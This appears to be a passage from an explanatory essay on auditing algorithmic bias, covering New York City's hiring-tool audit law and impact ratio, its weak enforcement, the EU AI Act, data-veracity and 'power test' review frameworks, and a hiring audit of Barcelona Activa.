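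The standards differ widely on the earlier question about management analysts. The benchmark for difference awareness counts a greater effort to represent Black Americans as the correct answer. An official applying the executive order could regard that answer as an example of the bias the order forbids. Under Claude's written traits, the model should set out several perspectives on social justice without taking a side, and OpenAI's grader would mark down a model that gave any answer as its own opinion. Murray-Rust and colleagues would add that declining to choose is also a position. A model can be scored consistently against any of these standards, but the score cannot show whether the standard is the right one.

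### Errors that no position excuses

A company would misuse the idea that every answer comes from a particular standpoint if it defended its model's faults as a point of view. Haraway and Harding wanted people to state their position so that others could challenge it. Murray-Rust and colleagues write that holding a position should require something of its owner, and they accept that "bias" is the right word where a law or a benchmark supplies a standard.

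Many faults can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on one's worldview. If a sentence already settles the answer, a model that changes its label because the name in the sentence changed is wrong, whatever one thinks of Sweden or Algeria. A false statement about who won an election is wrong from every political position. Engineers can correct these errors with ordinary tests and further training, without first agreeing on what a human is.

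The matrix can also reveal faults where people share no standard, because it compares what makers intended with what their system does. The makers of C4 wanted to remove offensive text, but their filter disproportionately removed African American English, which they would presumably count as a failure by their own aims. The comparison is less useful when makers get exactly what they wanted. If a company set out to build a chatbot that favoured one party and succeeded, the last two columns would match, and critics would have to object to the intention itself.

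## Reviewing a whole system: legal bias audits and broader tests

AI companies that want US federal contracts must now measure the political bias of their models. Employers in New York City have had a comparable duty since July 2023, when the city began enforcing a law on hiring and promotion software. The law requires only a narrow test, but it has produced three years of evidence about what happens when bias audits are compulsory.

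### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor cannot have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and describe the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

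The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the retailer's screen passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 for every group would mean demographic parity. Auditors calculate this ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but they don't have to check age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.75, which is below the 80% guideline, and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants can still sue.

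The city's rule for applying the law includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. But an auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that is less than 2% of the data, so the auditor would not have to calculate this one. Another 250 applicants, whose sex or race the vendor did not know, appear in the audit only as a total.

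A tool that scored applicants at random and passed the top 30% would predict nothing about anyone's work, but like the retailer's coin toss, it would look fair if enough people applied. With 5,000 applicants in each of two groups, both selection rates would be very close to 30%, and the lower ratio would average about 0.98, getting closer to 1 as the groups grew. With only 50 in each group, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.8 about half the time. But the city allows vendors to pool data from several employers, so a useless tool with many customers would still get a ratio near 1.

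Some tools score applicants without choosing among them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This comparison can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the retailer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

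A tool can also fall outside the law. The rule covers a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. For example, a recruiter who gives equal weight to the score and the application form needs no audit.

### Compliance and enforcement

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites two studies of how employers responded. In 2024, Wright and colleagues found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted a bias audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

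An outsider cannot tell how many of the other 95% broke the law, because an employer whose tools fall outside the definition does not have to publish an audit. The 96% is just as hard to interpret, because an employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it. The published audits therefore probably look better than a full set would.

The latest official review came from the New York State Comptroller in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about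 hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

Those lost calls matter because the department relied on complaints to find violations. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department had not received a significant number of complaints. If real callers fared like the testers, the department would have heard only one telephone complaint in four. Mayuga also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. Another city office could advise on technical questions, but Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the department did not consistently ask for help deciding which tools the law covered.

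The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement in every area the department oversees. Better enforcement should produce more audits with fewer mistakes, but each would still report the same ratio.

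Cunningham and Witt describe different rules in other American states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Starting in October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants a tool's purpose, the data it analyses and where the data came from, but it will not require a bias audit. Applicants in Connecticut will therefore know more about a tool's purpose than those in New York, but may have no figures on whom it rejects.

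### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems used in employment as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, allow for human oversight, and monitor how the systems perform after release. Galdón-Clavell reports that the deadline for high-risk systems moved to 2 December 2027 after lawmakers agreed amendments in May 2026.

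Some organizations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, explain that the organization must describe the setting, identify who might be affected, assess the risks, and plan how to reduce them and correct mistakes. This covers much that New York's ratio omits, such as what happens to someone after a wrong decision. But the Act encourages organizations to involve affected groups only "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu think the delay gives regulators time to require this involvement for important public uses and to add a question about what would happen without AI.

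### Whether data still represent people truthfully

Researchers have proposed broader reviews that begin before anyone calculates a ratio. Adebamowo (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, asks whether data still represent people truthfully at the time of use, not only at collection. For example, researchers may record a patient's ancestry for one study, a data archive may shorten it to a single word, and a company may later build a product on that word. None of these steps looks like an error, but the word may no longer support the claim the company bases on it.

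Adebamowo followed data through collection, storage, linkage, modelling and use, and asked at each step what must stay the same for the data to keep their meaning. This produced four areas for review. The table applies them to a polygenic risk score, which estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease.

| Area | What reviewers ask | For a polygenic score |
|---|---|---|
| Material provenance | Can we reconstruct how the data reached their present form? | Can we trace the score from the original genetic samples to the clinic? |
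| Informational descriptors | Do the labels, categories and proxies still mean what users think they mean? | How did the researchers define "European" or "African", and does the definition suit these patients? |
| Normative authorization | Do the original permissions cover this use? | Does the volunteers' consent cover treatment decisions in a population that was not in the study? |
| Relational community | Can the people affected challenge or influence the use? | Can patients from populations the study left out contest a recommendation? |

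To calculate such a score, researchers first estimate how strongly each of many genetic variants is associated with the disease. They then add up a person's variants:

score = sum over variants of (estimated effect × number of copies the person has)

If three variants have estimated effects of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The arithmetic is the same for everybody, but the estimated effects come from a particular group of volunteers. Many of the variants tend to occur near ones that cause disease, rather than causing it themselves, and that pattern differs between populations.

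Adebamowo cites an analysis by Martin and colleagues in which scores derived from people of European ancestry were several times more accurate for Europeans than for people of African ancestry. Accuracy fell roughly in line with genetic distance from the original volunteers. An engineer who reran the code would get identical scores, and they would still do well on the data their makers used to check them. A hospital could take those results as proof that the scores are sound for all its patients. Adebamowo calls this a continuity trap, in which reviewers see that one thing has stayed intact and stop asking about the rest.

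People can also start to treat a population label as a natural fact that holds everywhere, even though the label itself stays the same. Researchers may carefully record where volunteers live, how they describe themselves and how closely they are related, and a later user may reduce all of that to "African". Adebamowo calls this descriptor sedimentation.

### Ten questions for reviewers

The paper turns the four areas into ten prompts that journal editors and ethics committees can put into a review form. In shortened form, they are:

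1. What does the study want to measure, and does its proxy track that in every population where the model will run?
2. Could the proxy reflect cost, access to care or office routine instead?
3. How did the labels arise, and could a negative label mean that nobody tested the patient?
4. What purpose does each social category serve, and can the researchers justify and revise it?
5. How did researchers construct the population descriptors, and do they hold in the new population?
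6. Does the paper say where its results may stop applying?
7. Can a reader reconstruct the data's origins, exclusions and changes?
8. Does the original consent or legal authority cover the new use?
9. Can affected communities challenge or influence the use?
10. Does the boldest claim go further than the weakest part of the data can support?

Prompt 3 can uncover a fault that fairness metrics miss. Suppose 20 people in every 100 have a disease in both of two groups, but doctors test 16 of the 20 in group A and only 8 in group B. The records show a disease rate of 16% in group A and 8% in group B. A model that reproduces these records perfectly has equal error rates when measured against them, but it predicts half as much disease in group B as in group A.

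Prompt 4 covers the role of a category because the same column can serve different purposes. Doctors may need patients' race to find out whether a hospital treats groups unequally. But some clinical tools have adjusted their results by race as if it were a stable biological trait, which changed who qualified for a referral or a treatment. Adebamowo would let a study use race for the first purpose but require a justification for the second.

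A review can also show that new technology represents people better than the old method did. Adebamowo describes research by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a model to predict patients' pain from knee X-rays. The model's measure of severity accounted for much more of the racial difference in pain than radiologists' standard grades did. The technical method corrected a flaw in human judgement, so an auditor would have been wrong to defend the established measure.

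To limit the work, Adebamowo reserves the full set of prompts for studies that make claims about subgroups, fairness, public health, treatment or use in new populations. Other studies need only prompt 10. A poor result can lead to a narrower claim, acceptance once the documentation is complete, or rejection. For example, researchers could publish the polygenic score as a score for people of European ancestry, but could not offer it as a clinical tool for populations in which it hasn't been shown to work. Adebamowo adds that the right response is to build a better score, because narrowing the claim leaves patients in those populations without one that works for them.

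### What the review adds to older methods

Adebamowo says that construct validity establishes whether a measure captures a construct, while a veracity review also examines whether the construct is an ethically appropriate target. Adebamowo's main example is the health-cost algorithm, which a conventional validity test would supposedly have cleared. This is unconvincing because Jacobs and Wallach's tests assess a measure against the construct the hospital says it cares about. That construct was need, so cost fails the tests even though it is a valid measure of spending.

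The case for something new is stronger on permission and community. A vaccination record may be a valid measure of whether someone has had a vaccine. If a health agency collected it to track immunization and another agency uses it to enforce unrelated laws, it remains just as valid, but people did not provide the information for that purpose. A construct validity review could cover this under the consequences of use, but Adebamowo's form makes reviewers ask about it every time.

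The idea that categories have a history comes from critical data studies. Adebamowo claims to add a structured review that ends in a decision about one proposed use, which would help because dataset histories rarely lead to a firm conclusion. Reviewers use a supplementary rubric to rate the risk in each area as low, moderate or high. They could still disagree about the rating, and Adebamowo concedes that many committees lack members with the necessary mix of expertise in genetics, epidemiology and sociology.

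### The power test

Unlike a veracity review, which examines a claim made with data, Ragnedda and Ruiu's "power test" examines the organization that uses data to make decisions. Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about what they call bias laundering, in which an organization turns a political choice into a technical target, passes an audit against that target, and presents the result to the public as backed by the audit. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because the auditor accepts the target as given.

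The test has four questions, which the table applies to the retailer's hiring screen.

| Question | What the audit should document | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective and proxies, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation | Why did managers blame the choice of staff instead of the training or pay? |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data, model and equipment, and whether the organization can inspect the system or leave | Can the retailer test the vendor's model, or change vendor and keep its records? |
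| Who receives the benefits and bears the errors? | Where savings, delays, paperwork and mistakes fall | Does the retailer save recruiters' time while good applicants lose interviews? |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can get information, correct data, reach a responsible person and obtain a remedy | Can a rejected applicant get somebody to look again? |

Asking the first question would reveal a problem that measurement tests can miss, such as the retailer's wish to screen out future union members. An audit that recorded who chose that objective, and which alternatives they rejected, would document the objective itself.

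Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the questions to existing procedures, some of which already cover part of them, rather than create a new regulator or an extra audit. The risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, includes a decision on whether to go ahead with a system, and UNESCO's ethical assessment includes the question of whether using AI is justified. Britain has a standard form on which public bodies describe who owns a system and why they use it. Ragnedda and Ruiu would apply the test mainly to systems with a large effect on people's lives, such as those used in employment, welfare and policing, and would allow a confidential annex for genuine trade secrets.

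Their essay overstates what a better target achieved in the health-cost case. They say it raised the share of Black patients selected to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, and the retrained models fell well short of it. They were still right to ask who chose the target.

### How practitioners handle assumptions

All of these reviews depend on people who can say what they assumed. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning, including engineers, data scientists, managers and an ethicist, for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025). In interviews of about an hour, they asked participants how they identify and deal with assumptions, then had them analyse aloud passages from the documentation of three language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2.

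Participants disagreed about what an assumption is. Some saw assumptions as fixed starting points outside the technical work. One developer's most basic assumption, for example, was that numbers can model human behaviour, since otherwise there would be no work to do. Others found assumptions inside particular steps, such as treating an empty cell as meaningless. This second kind is easier to find because it has an obvious purpose, but people also tend to accept it because the step is necessary.

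Most participants dealt with assumptions only after something surprised them. A technical lead described building a model, getting better results than expected, and only then checking whether a feature had leaked the answer. Another participant described the attitude as "innocent until proven guilty". This habit would catch some errors, but it would miss the retailer's unfair reviews, because the results of a screen trained on those reviews would match the managers' judgments and surprise nobody.

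Written records did not help much. Participants listed assumptions in change logs or in a section of a requirements document, usually without saying what each one was for, and rarely updated them. One participant admitted rewriting an assumption as a short, clear sentence and then forgetting the reasoning behind it. A data scientist went straight to a model's technical documents and benchmarks, and treated the accompanying safety reports like "terms and conditions".

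Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each assumption as a premise in an argument, next to the goal it supports. The premises cover how the people involved understand the goal, why their action is appropriate, and how it will achieve the goal. They apply this method to PaLM 2, whose makers answered "No" to a question on a standard form about whether they had given priority to any group of annotators. That answer depends on a particular idea of an inclusive group, and on the assumptions that doing nothing was better than adjusting the mix of people and that hiring without priorities would produce an inclusive group anyway.

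The retailer could write that a good review means good sales, that choosing different people is better than training the present staff, and that interviewing high scorers will raise sales. A critic could then check each claim, and to check the first they would look at how managers write reviews.

The study shows how recording can go wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers chose 22 people from 52 volunteers, most of them in richer countries, and people who answer a call to discuss their assumptions probably think about them more than their colleagues do. The researchers also report no trial of their format in a working team.

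### Seven stages of a job agency

Galdón-Clavell's paper is mainly about an audit that followed candidates through a whole hiring process. Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, uses a commercial search platform called TalentClue to find workers for employers. When an employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, who translates the requirements into filters and keywords. The platform returns the matching profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist and sends it to the employer, who makes the final decision. The audit divided this process into seven stages and used about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

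Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists were much less equal once Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
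| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Women were also more likely to be matched with lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for women than for men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors, so the mix of sectors does not fully explain it. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

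The audit found nobody aged 55 or over in the data, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio cannot show this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them while preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell could not tell which, and noticed the absence only by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics.

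Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.5% of their 285 pairings, compared with 11.9% for men. The agency forwarded none of the non-binary candidates to an employer. Galdón-Clavell treats the size of this gap as uncertain because the group is so small. Under New York's rule, an auditor could have left the group out of the ratios because it makes up far less than 2% of the data.

A test of TalentClue alone would have missed what the analysts did. They could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they did so or which keywords they used. The agency also did not know how the platform ranked candidates, because the vendor had not disclosed the method. Asking Ragnedda and Ruiu's question about control would have exposed both gaps before anyone calculated a rate.

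The result of an audit limited to total selection rates, like the ones New York requires, would have depended on the year. Galdón-Clavell goes too far in concluding that such an audit would have declared the system non-discriminatory. New York's ratio uses the share of candidates who move forward, so an auditor would apply it to the shortlist, not the final hires. In 2017, analysts shortlisted about 18% of candidates, and the rate for women was about 6.5 percentage points below the rate for men. If 18% was midway between the two rates, the ratio was about 0.69, which would have been hard to overlook. By 2022, the overall rate was about 9% and the gap was 1.3 points, for a ratio of about 0.87. A single ratio for all jobs would still have hidden the differences by pay and hours.

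The apparent equality among hires is weak evidence because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. The audit also does not establish what caused the gaps. It had no data on skills or experience, 24% of records did not list gender, and it could not separate the platform's influence from the analysts' choices or the mix of candidates. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, partly because the gap changed so much between 2017 and 2022. Galdón-Clavell's organization, Eticas, carries out audits and would have an interest in the extra work, but the figures support the recommendation.

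### Who acts on the findings

Ragnedda and Ruiu expect people to object that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or the people affected. However, they argue that choosing a target is already a policy decision, and that an auditor can record who made it without taking it over. This argument justifies disclosure, but disclosure changes little unless someone else has the power to respond. For public systems, Ragnedda and Ruiu would give buyers some of that power through contracts that guarantee access for independent tests and a way to leave without losing essential data. A city could then respond to an audit by cancelling the contract, without needing the auditor to make policy.

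Broad reviews can also turn into paperwork. A designer interviewed by Mothilal and colleagues described a risk questionnaire that nearly every project failed in some respect, which meant the team had to write a plan to control the risks. The designer's colleagues complained that even a horrific system would be acceptable because "we can just write a control plan". A power test could also become a formality if teams simply write a paragraph for each of its four questions. Adebamowo's graded outcomes offer some protection because a poor answer can restrict or stop a project. But that protection depends on how well the committee applies them, and New York's inspectors missed at least 16 potential problems even in audits with a fixed format and a simple formula.

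Consultation is even easier to fake. Adebamowo considers token consultation, diversity statements and naming a community among the least reliable signs that people have influence. Research in Nigeria found that people who gave samples to biobanks had strong preferences about sharing, feedback and how long their consent should last, and listing a community as a partner protects none of these. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say over a system's objectives before anyone uses it. An auditor could check this by asking what the consultation changed. If the target, the data and the decision to go ahead all stayed the same, the organization should have to explain why it rejected what people told it.

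It is harder to establish whether broader reviews improve outcomes. Adebamowo checked the four areas against published failures, which shows that they can describe known faults, but not that a committee would have found those faults in advance. Galdón-Clavell found previously unknown problems in a working system, but the study ended before anyone could compare results with and without changes based on the audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu offer an argument but did not run a trial.

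A direct test would randomly assign projects to an ordinary bias audit or a broader review, then compare what happened to the people affected. It would need to be large. If 20% of ordinary projects had a seriously wrong target and the review halved that share, researchers would need about 200 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn something from far fewer projects by training two models for each, one on the original target and one on the target reviewers recommended, and comparing whom each model would select. Obermeyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison with patients from a single hospital.
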